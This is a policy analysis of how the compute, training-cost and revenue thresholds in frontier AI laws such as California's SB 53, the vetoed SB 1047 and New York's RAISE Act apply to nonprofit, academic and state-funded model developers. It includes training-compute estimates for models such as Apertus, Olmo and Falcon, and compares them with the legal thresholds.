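# How revenue and compute thresholds in frontier AI laws treat nonprofit and academic model developers

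## The thresholds, and the developers outside the corporate pledges

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such state law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and the European Union's AI Act also has rules for the largest models. Lawmakers were concerned about severe harms, such as a model giving expert help to someone building a biological weapon. Most AI developers will never train a model that capable, so each law needs a way to identify the few developers it covers.

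Frontier AI laws usually use a threshold to decide which developers to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. In the United States, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, whether or not anyone suspects that it is badly run. A threshold in an AI law likewise sorts developers before anyone has examined a model. This is easy to administer and lets developers work out in advance whether they are covered, but the law may cover the wrong developers where the chosen number is a poor guide to the danger.

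SB 53 uses two thresholds to classify developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when deploying a new one. A frontier developer with annual gross revenues above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators set both thresholds with companies in mind, but some organisations that train language models are nonprofit institutes, universities or publicly funded projects that do not sell models as their main business. It is not obvious on which side of such thresholds these noncommercial developers fall, or should fall.

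### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractional values. (Hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The legal thresholds concern the total.)

For the language models at issue here, a rule of thumb gives the total with fair accuracy:

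training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four.

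Under the rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/1,200 of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws and about 1/120 of the 10^25 threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. To reach 10^26, a developer would need something like a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

For sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula also covers a single training run, whereas SB 53 adds up the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification. Anyone who knows the two inputs can still do the calculation, so the several noncommercial developers that publish everything about their models in effect publish their training compute too.

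### Four kinds of test

Four quantities matter in the debate over these laws: compute, training cost, the developer's revenue, and the capability a model has shown in testing. (Bommasani and colleagues group compute and money together as "cost-level" properties.) All four are proxies for risk, and they fail in different cases.

A compute test uses the size of the training run to estimate what a model can do, and therefore how much damage its misuse or failure could cause. Its appeal is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute while still drawing up the budget, methods for measuring it are fairly well settled, and the data centre operator may be able to check the figure. But Bommasani and colleagues list many defects. Better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Models for different media use very different amounts. Developers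 now spend more computation when a model is answering questions, so training accounts for less of the total. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes compute harder to count because it is unclear whose operations to include. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as a first filter to find developers who may deserve a closer look.

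A cost test sets the threshold in dollars. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used $100 million. Training cost is a proxy for compute and, to some extent, for the developer's resources, because anyone who can spend $100 million on one model can presumably afford a safety team. Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers, and noncommercial projects show why. A university group that trains on a publicly owned supercomputer may never receive a bill at market rates, so someone has to decide what the machine time was worth.

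Revenue describes the developer rather than the model, and a revenue threshold is meant to spare developers that could not bear the burden of compliance. Bommasani and colleagues accept that an exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate where lawmakers want to protect young companies. They are wary of general tests of company size because small organisations can build influential and possibly dangerous models, their example being the Chinese company DeepSeek, and because a size test alone would cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Pairing revenue with compute, as SB 53 does, addresses the second concern, since a supermarket chain does not train a model with 10^26 operations, but it does not address the first. A start-up with low revenue usually has limited means, but a noncommercial institute funded by a state budget or an endowment may have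 little revenue and a great deal of money.

The last of the four tests is capability. A developer or an outside evaluator could measure, for example, how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, and the law could attach duties to a high score. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring the danger that lawmakers care about. It also comes latest, because a model must exist before anyone can evaluate it, and a duty about how to conduct the training is of little use if the developer learns of it afterwards. Experts also disagree about which evaluations to trust. Open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download and run, help with this because outsiders can repeat the tests on the released model without asking permission.

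Open release, by contrast, makes it harder to measure the number of people who use a model, which Bommasani and colleagues also discuss. A company that serves its model from its own computers can count its customers, but a developer that has put the weights online may not know how many people run them, or for what.

The choice between a compute test and a revenue test changes which developers the law covers. The version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's signature set a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it could cover a different group of companies from SB 53, which uses a revenue threshold. It also helps if outsiders can check whether a developer meets the test. Bommasani and colleagues recall an earlier New York AI rule that let regulated bodies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. They say this led to widespread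 "null compliance", in which few acted as though the rule applied to them.

### Who the noncommercial developers are

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, in 2014. It releases its OLMo language models with their training data and code. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a volunteer group on a chat server and later became a nonprofit research institute. Bommasani and colleagues give its Pythia models as their example of a fully open release. The Swiss AI Initiative is a public research effort led by ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology. It trained its Apertus models on a national supercomputer.

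The remaining developers are in Abu Dhabi. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) hosts LLM360, a project that publishes models along with the intermediate records of their training. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute, makes the Falcon models.

These organisations are funded very differently. EleutherAI has relied on donations and borrowed computing time, whereas TII is backed by one of the wealthiest governments in the world. But they all publish model weights, and nobody can recall a published model. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can switch the model off or add a filter. If Ai2 discovered such a flaw in a model it had published, it could withdraw the download page, but existing copies would still work.

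### What the companies have promised, and who signed

Companies have also made voluntary safety pledges, which have no legal force. Two of these relate most directly to severe risk, and their signatories are easy to check.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves, the signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot. They agreed to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France. Other promises cover current good practice, such as red-teaming (having people attack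 the model to find its weaknesses) and securing "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

Sixteen organisations signed at the outset. Nine were American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and TII from the United Arab Emirates. TII is the only noncommercial developer among them. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent at the time and G42 has Emirati state money behind it, but both sell AI. The UK government's press release described all sixteen, including TII, as "AI tech companies", which suggests that nobody gave much thought to the difference between commercial and noncommercial developers.

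The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page notes that the list of signatories grew on 7 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes four companies that were not on the original list: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. With these additions, one of the twenty signatories is noncommercial.

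In the same index, which is undated, METR placed TII among six signatories that had not yet published a safety framework. The other five were companies, including Mistral AI, so TII's status as a state institute hardly explains the omission. A likelier reason is that the commitments apply only to "frontier" AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The text sets no compute threshold and gives no outside body the job of deciding which models qualify. An institute whose models trail the leaders can therefore sign, conclude in good faith that it has no frontier model, and do nothing more.

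Some of the Seoul terms also suit an institute like TII poorly. The security promise covers model weights only before release, so it does not protect an open model afterwards. Signatories are to define their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". TII's home government is the United Arab Emirates, whose capital emirate, Abu Dhabi, owns and funds the institute, so consulting it is not independent oversight.

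The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter and more corporate. Six executives signed the single page with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for theirs. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the wording, the accord concerns "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Each signatory is to do four things:

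- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not break into technical systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- put an independent committee of the board of directors in charge of oversight.

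No nonprofit, university or state institute is on this list, and several large companies are also missing. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that none of them signed. Ai2 has a board and a staff, so it could probably meet all four terms if it chose to. A research programme shared between two Swiss universities has no board of directors of its own from which to form a committee.

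The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The White House has since set dates. After a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), it announced that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. These are still promises, but outsiders can at least notice a missed date.

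A third pledge, made between these two at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, did attract another publicly funded developer. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists BharatGen among the signatories of the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments". BharatGen is a language-model project funded by the Indian government and based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. But the pledge covers matters such as measuring how people use AI in the economy, and it does not replace a promise about severe risk.

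Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss AI Initiative, LLM360 and MBZUAI appear on neither the Seoul list nor the White House one, and TII appears only on the first. Their absence arguably matters little while their models are well behind the best. The Seoul commitments would impose no requirements on such models, and a small institute that publishes its data and code already discloses more than most signatories. This argument holds only if the gap to the frontier stays large and compute remains a decent guide to danger. If either condition fails, only the law can impose a duty on these developers.

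Whether it does so depends on three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the developer is covered, given its compute, its spending and whatever counts as its revenue. The second is which duties a covered developer has, which could be a report at release, a full risk framework or something in between. The third is whether anyone can enforce those duties, since the developer may be a charity with few assets, a university in Zurich or an arm of a foreign state.

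## How nonprofit and academic developers measure against the thresholds

No noncommercial developer appears to have trained a model of its own past the EU's 10^25 line, let alone the American one at 10^26. The Swiss AI Initiative has probably come closest. Its larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

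The EU threshold is 1.6 times this estimate, and the American threshold is 16 times it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote a short script to count the network's main operations instead of using the rule. The script includes the comparisons between tokens that the rule leaves out, and it gives 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The thresholds are about 1.5 and 15 times that figure. The 7% difference does not move Apertus across either threshold, but a developer very near one could fall on either side depending on how it counts.

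In July 2026 the two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, for a total of 17 trillion. Under the rule, that comes to 7.1 × 10^24 operations. A model of this size crosses 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens (22 trillion by the detailed count), so a few more such updates would bring it over the threshold if operations are counted cumulatively across versions.

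A new model could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold sooner. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues list larger models first among their future directions. A successor with 110 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and be an ordinary step up in scale. Reaching 10^26 would take about 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, and nothing suggests that the Swiss team intends this. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus is not about competing with private companies' frontier models.

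### The largest noncommercial models

The table applies the same rule to other models that noncommercial developers trained from scratch. The last three columns divide the result by each legal threshold, so a figure below 1 means the model is below that threshold.

| Model and year | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | ÷ 10^23 | ÷ 10^25 | ÷ 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.071 |
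| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10^24 | 51 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| K2 65B (2024) | LLM360 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
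| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9 | 0.039 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 | 0.57 | 0.0057 | 0.00057 |

Noncommercial developers use this rule themselves. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on the previous Olmo generation, compares models with it. Some entries in the table are still a little low. The 12.25 trillion tokens in *K2-V2* (2025) cover only the main training phase, after which MBZUAI trained the model further on more specialised text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 5.5 trillion tokens of general training, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each on selected material, and a final 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The table includes all of these but leaves out post-training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions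 and reason through problems. *LLM360 K2* (2025) offers a check on the figure for the older K2, putting its compute about 35% below that of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so K2 would have taken about 5.5 × 10^23.

Every model in the table except GPT-NeoX-20B was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the European Commission's indicative mark for a general-purpose model. None reaches the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk, and all used less than a tenth of the state laws' compute thresholds. The highest training compute in the table has also risen slowly. TII trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on as many as 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, and Apertus used less than twice as much compute two years later.

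Compute is a poor guide to which of these models is the most capable. Ettinger and colleagues tested several of them on the same benchmarks. On the 2025 questions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1%, the instruction-tuned K2-V2 70.3% and the instruction-tuned Apertus 70B 0.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 57.5%, 64.0% and 27.9% respectively. Apertus took nearly six times as much compute as Olmo 3. The comparison is not entirely fair to Apertus, since Ai2 chose the tests, and the Swiss team had spread its training over more than 1,800 languages and had not yet taught the model to reason at length. But Ai2 added lengthy reasoning in post-training, which took about nine of the project's 56 days and would add little to the total operations that a compute threshold counts.

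### Models built on a company's weights

Ai2's largest release, Tülu 3 405B, is not in the table because Ai2 did not train it from scratch. Ai2 (2025) describes it as the first use of fully open post-training methods at the largest scale. Ai2 started from the published weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and did the post-training on 256 chips. The compute behind the released model is therefore nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although Ai2 performed only a small fraction of it. Even with Meta's training included, the total is below the American threshold, which is 2.6 times as large.

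In March 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, released a model that *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents as the first trillion-parameter scientific model of its kind. The laboratory trained it on 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the EU line of 10^25. This estimate counts only the parameters active at a time, about 22 billion, because Intern-S1-Pro is a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25, which is past the line but overstates the compute used. To pass 10^25 on 6 trillion tokens, the model would need about 280 billion active parameters.

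That figure excludes the compute used to train the earlier models on which Intern-S1-Pro was built. The laboratory made it by enlarging its own Intern-S1, which it had built on a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen3 model had about 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the training of Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro brings the total to about 6 × 10^24, close to Apertus. Intern-S1-Pro therefore falls anywhere from a twelfth of the EU threshold to well over half of it, depending on how much of the earlier training a law attributes to the last developer. Attribution also matters for the American thresholds. If a company published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a university laboratory could modify them on a modest cluster, and only the wording of the statute would determine whether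 the laboratory had become a frontier developer.

### What public supercomputers could do

Noncommercial developers might stay below the thresholds because they lack the machines or because they choose to spend their computing time differently. A simple calculation helps to tell these apart. A recent AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. It never sustains that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another, so engineers speak of utilisation, the share of the maximum that they achieve. For 10,000 such chips at 40% utilisation:

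10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, about 289 days.

Utilisation of 40% is optimistic, judging by the noncommercial projects' own training runs. Olmo 3's general training used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days, including crashes, which works out at about 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or 30% utilisation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per chip for Apertus at full scale, which is about 32% utilisation at 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token. They estimate that training Apertus would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including failures and restarts. Average utilisation over those 90 days would be 21%.

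The next table shows how long entire public machines would need at 40% utilization and at the 21% from the Apertus estimate. It assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, except on Aurora, where each GPU has two tiles that each perform about 0.4 × 10^15.

| Machine | Chips | 10^25 at 40% | 10^25 at 21% | 10^26 at 40% | 10^26 at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Bristol) | 5,448 | 53 days | 100 days | 531 days | 1,004 days |
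| Alps (Lugano) | 10,752 | 27 days | 51 days | 269 days | 509 days |
| JUPITER (Jülich) | about 24,000 | 12 days | 23 days | 121 days | 228 days |
| El Capitan (Livermore) | about 44,000 | 7 days | 12 days | 66 days | 124 days |
| Aurora (Argonne) | 127,488 tiles | 6 days | 11 days | 57 days | 107 days |

All five machines could exceed the EU compute threshold within about three months. JUPITER, Europe's largest, could exceed the American threshold within the year, even at the slower rate. The existing hardware is therefore powerful enough, at least in theory, and the limit is how much of it any one project can use.

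Governments build these machines for many users. Climate scientists, physicists and chemists compete for time on them, usually through committees that award fixed allotments, and El Capitan mainly runs simulations for the American nuclear weapons programme. Apertus was the largest job that Alps had run, yet it used between 2,048 and 4,096 of the 10,752 chips, at most 38%, over several months. Even so, CSCS had to reserve part of the machine, keep spare nodes ready for hardware failures, raise the time limit for a single job to 48 hours, and postpone software updates on the nodes involved. Components failed every few hours on average, so the team saved its progress every 250 steps. CSCS is also opening a service that runs Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics, which will leave less computing time for training.

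Aurora's figures are even more clearly upper limits. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Intel, which makes Aurora's chips, trained language models there. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 tiles, or 2.4% of the machine. Its largest test used 12,288 tiles, just under a tenth of the machine, and reached about 90% of the speed that ideal scaling from 384 tiles would give. That efficiency might not hold across the whole machine. Apertus fell to 80% of ideal scaling at 4,096 chips when its team divided a fixed amount of work among more chips.

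On 4,096 chips at the Apertus rate, a run of 10^26 operations would last more than three and a half years and use some 75 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 for Apertus. No research council is likely to approve that for one model. Newer machines could shorten such a run. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced Solstice, a system for Argonne with 100,000 chips, each roughly twice as fast as an H100. If it performs as specified, it could reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 40% utilization, or in under a month at 21%. A laboratory director could conceivably approve a few weeks on one machine.

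### How many models will pass 10^26

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecasts that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Law firms that advise on these statutes often repeat this forecast. The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

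Epoch AI estimates the compute of each future year's largest training run from hardware investment, the operations per second that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many models exceed a given compute threshold. In the central scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, and 235 models exceed the threshold by then. A cautious scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion, gives 61, and an aggressive one, in which that cluster costs about $1 trillion, gives 528. For 2027, the cautious scenario gives about 10 models and the aggressive one about 80, an eightfold range around the single figure of 30 that the law firms quote.

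Epoch AI's count also differs from what a law would count. It includes only publicly known models that are "notable", such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. It treats all versions that share one original training run as a single model, so the total is a poor guide to how often developers would owe a transparency report. The count has no separate figure for noncommercial developers.

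The models in the first table give a rough idea of when a noncommercial developer might reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. From BLOOM in mid-2022 to Apertus in September 2025, the largest noncommercial training run grew about 16 times, or 2.4 times a year. At that pace, a noncommercial developer would reach the threshold in late 2028. From Falcon 180B to Apertus, growth was only about 1.3 times a year, which would put the date in the mid-2030s. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on a handful of models, and a single government deciding to fund a much larger run would invalidate either one. Still, both growth rates are well below the 4.6 times a year that Epoch AI projects for the largest runs. If noncommercial developers do cross the threshold, they will probably do so long after the leading companies, with models that are by then far from the frontier.

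Moving to sparse models could further delay crossing the compute threshold. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models. Training a model with 300 billion total parameters, 20 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less compute than was used to train K2-V2, which has under a quarter as many total parameters.

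### Who has more than $500 million a year

The revenue test in the state laws divides these developers quite differently. Large universities are far above the $500 million threshold. Harvard had operating revenue of about $6.7 billion in the year to June 2025. The University of California, whose campuses and hospitals belong to one public corporation, takes in more than $50 billion a year, with patient care the largest source. ETH Zurich has an income of roughly 2 billion Swiss francs, mostly from the federal government, and EPFL has somewhat over 1 billion. Hardly any of this money has to do with AI, since universities reach the threshold by treating patients, teaching students and running laboratories.

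Research institutes, by contrast, fall below the revenue threshold. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page records a combined award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in August 2025, one of the largest grants to any open-model project. Even if Ai2 had booked the entire sum in one year, it would have needed almost $350 million more to reach the threshold. EleutherAI, which depends on donations, is much further below. TII and MBZUAI are harder to place because little about their accounts is public.

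Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 32B cost $2.75 million, at $2 per H100 hour. At that price, and at the speed of Olmo 3's general training, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million and 10^26 about $185 million. The larger sum is more than Ai2's entire award, which also has to pay for staff and other models. It is under 3% of Harvard's annual revenue and less than 0.4% of the University of California's. Most university income is tied to a purpose, so neither university could simply redirect it, but their priorities are more of an obstacle than their means.

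A large American university that trained a model past 10^26 operations would very likely become a large frontier developer under the state laws immediately, because its hospital and tuition revenue would put it over the $500 million threshold. Ai2 could train the same model and remain an ordinary frontier developer, with fewer duties. Some institutions could fall above or below the threshold depending on how far gifts, grants and state appropriations count as "gross revenues", but the University of California would exceed it either way, since its patient revenue alone is many times $500 million.

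## The training-cost tests that California and New York abandoned

A training-cost test treats an institute that pays for a training run from a donation, a state grant or an endowment the same as a company that pays from sales. California legislators passed a bill with such a test in August 2024, and New York legislators did so in June 2025, but both states later settled on a revenue test instead.

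### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a "covered model", and to be able to shut the model down promptly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could be expected to perform about as well. Later amendments dropped the performance comparison and added a cost threshold, so in the version that reached the governor, training had to take more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

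Since a model had to meet both conditions, the cost condition could only narrow the bill's coverage. Whether it did depended on the price of computation. At the price and speed of Ai2's Olmo 3 run, 10^26 operations cost about $185 million, so any model over the compute threshold would also be over the cost threshold. But if the price fell below $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost less than the $100 million threshold. The cost condition would then be stricter, and the bill would exclude more large models as hardware got cheaper.

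The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Noncommercial developers could therefore have done a great deal of fine-tuning without taking on those duties. The operations threshold is more than four times what the Swiss team used to train Apertus 70B from scratch, and that much computing would cost about $55 million at Olmo 3's rates. The rule would not have applied to Ai2's Tülu 3 405B because Meta had trained the underlying Llama model with only 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a covered model.

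Academics still objected, largely because the bill might limit the models available to them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a Fortune column in August 2024 that it would harm universities, the public sector and small firms. She argued that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage them from publishing weights. University researchers rely on published weights because few of them can afford to train comparable models.

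Wiener replied that the thresholds did not cover universities and start-ups, and he also amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control. In August he added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning to protect people who adapt open models. These changes addressed the direct burden on researchers but could not settle Li's larger point, which depended on whether a company such as Meta would keep publishing its biggest models once the state could sue it over their misuse.

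Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlights his concern about which models the bill covered. Before the veto, another firm, Pillsbury, had pointed out that the bill applied to all large-scale models regardless of their potential for harm. In his veto message, Newsom raised the related objection that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the most expensive ones, a concern that a revenue test does not address.

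### The RAISE bill as passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE, reused both of SB 1047's main numbers. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. A "large developer" was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for all such models, over any number of years.

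Large developers had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, arising in specified ways. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Person" included companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", so the term would have covered a charity such as Ai2 but arguably not a state research institute such as TII.

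The bill defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". An earlier print from the New York State Senate referred to compute used in training a model, without the word "final", so the change probably spared developers from counting pilot and failed runs. Developers were to make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, based on average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began, so an institute that had negotiated a discount would still have had to use the published prices.

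Free computing time is harder to classify. If a national laboratory lets a nonprofit use $120 million worth of machine time, it is unclear whether the nonprofit has "spent" anything. The reference to market prices suggests that legislators wanted to measure the value of the computation, but the words "incurred" and "spent" suggest that only the developer's own expenses count. SB 1047 had avoided this difficulty by valuing the computing power at market prices, whether or not anyone paid for it.

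RAISE also counted a model distilled from a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The earlier print set no minimum cost in that definition. A developer became a large developer only when its total compute cost for frontier models passed $100 million, so an institute that distilled such models for $6 million each would have had no obligations until its 17th. Olmo 3 32B, at an estimated $2.75 million, would have fallen below the $5 million minimum even if Ai2 had distilled it from a frontier model.

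The bill did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". It did not define academic research, and "to the extent" implies that a university could be exempt for its research and still owe duties for a model it sold commercially. Ai2 and EleutherAI are not accredited colleges, so the exemption would not have covered even their academic work.

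The bill's next sentence covered transfers. If a developer transferred the "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer". This rule applied to all developers, not just exempt universities. Combined with the university exemption, it meant that a university could train a frontier model as research and sell it outright to a spin-off company, which would then take on the duties.

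By contrast, a university that releases a model's weights under an open licence normally keeps its own rights and gives everyone else permission to use the model. Because no one receives the full rights, no one replaces the university as the large developer. If the release counted as academic research, a frontier model could have been in worldwide use without anyone owing duties for it under the bill.

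The AI Alliance (2025), an open-source association of technology companies and universities, raised a different objection. It wrote to the leaders of both houses on 10 June, two days before the bill passed, claiming to speak for "academic experts, and nonprofits" among others. It argued that developers of open models cannot foresee or prevent what others do with them, so the bill would effectively ban releasing large ones. It also called the number of training operations a poor proxy for risk.

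The bill did limit developers' responsibility for other people's actions. Harm caused by someone else counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The Alliance's argument still has some force against the ban on risky deployment, because the developer of an open model cannot recall it after publication and has to judge the risk beforehand.

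### Revenue replaces cost in California

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in final form in June 2025. In SB 53, as amended on 8 July, Wiener sought to implement the report's recommendations. That version identified large developers by compute alone, with no cost or revenue test.

A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million a year to the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". That version placed all its main duties on large developers, so a developer below the revenue threshold would not have had to produce a safety protocol or transparency report, however large its model.

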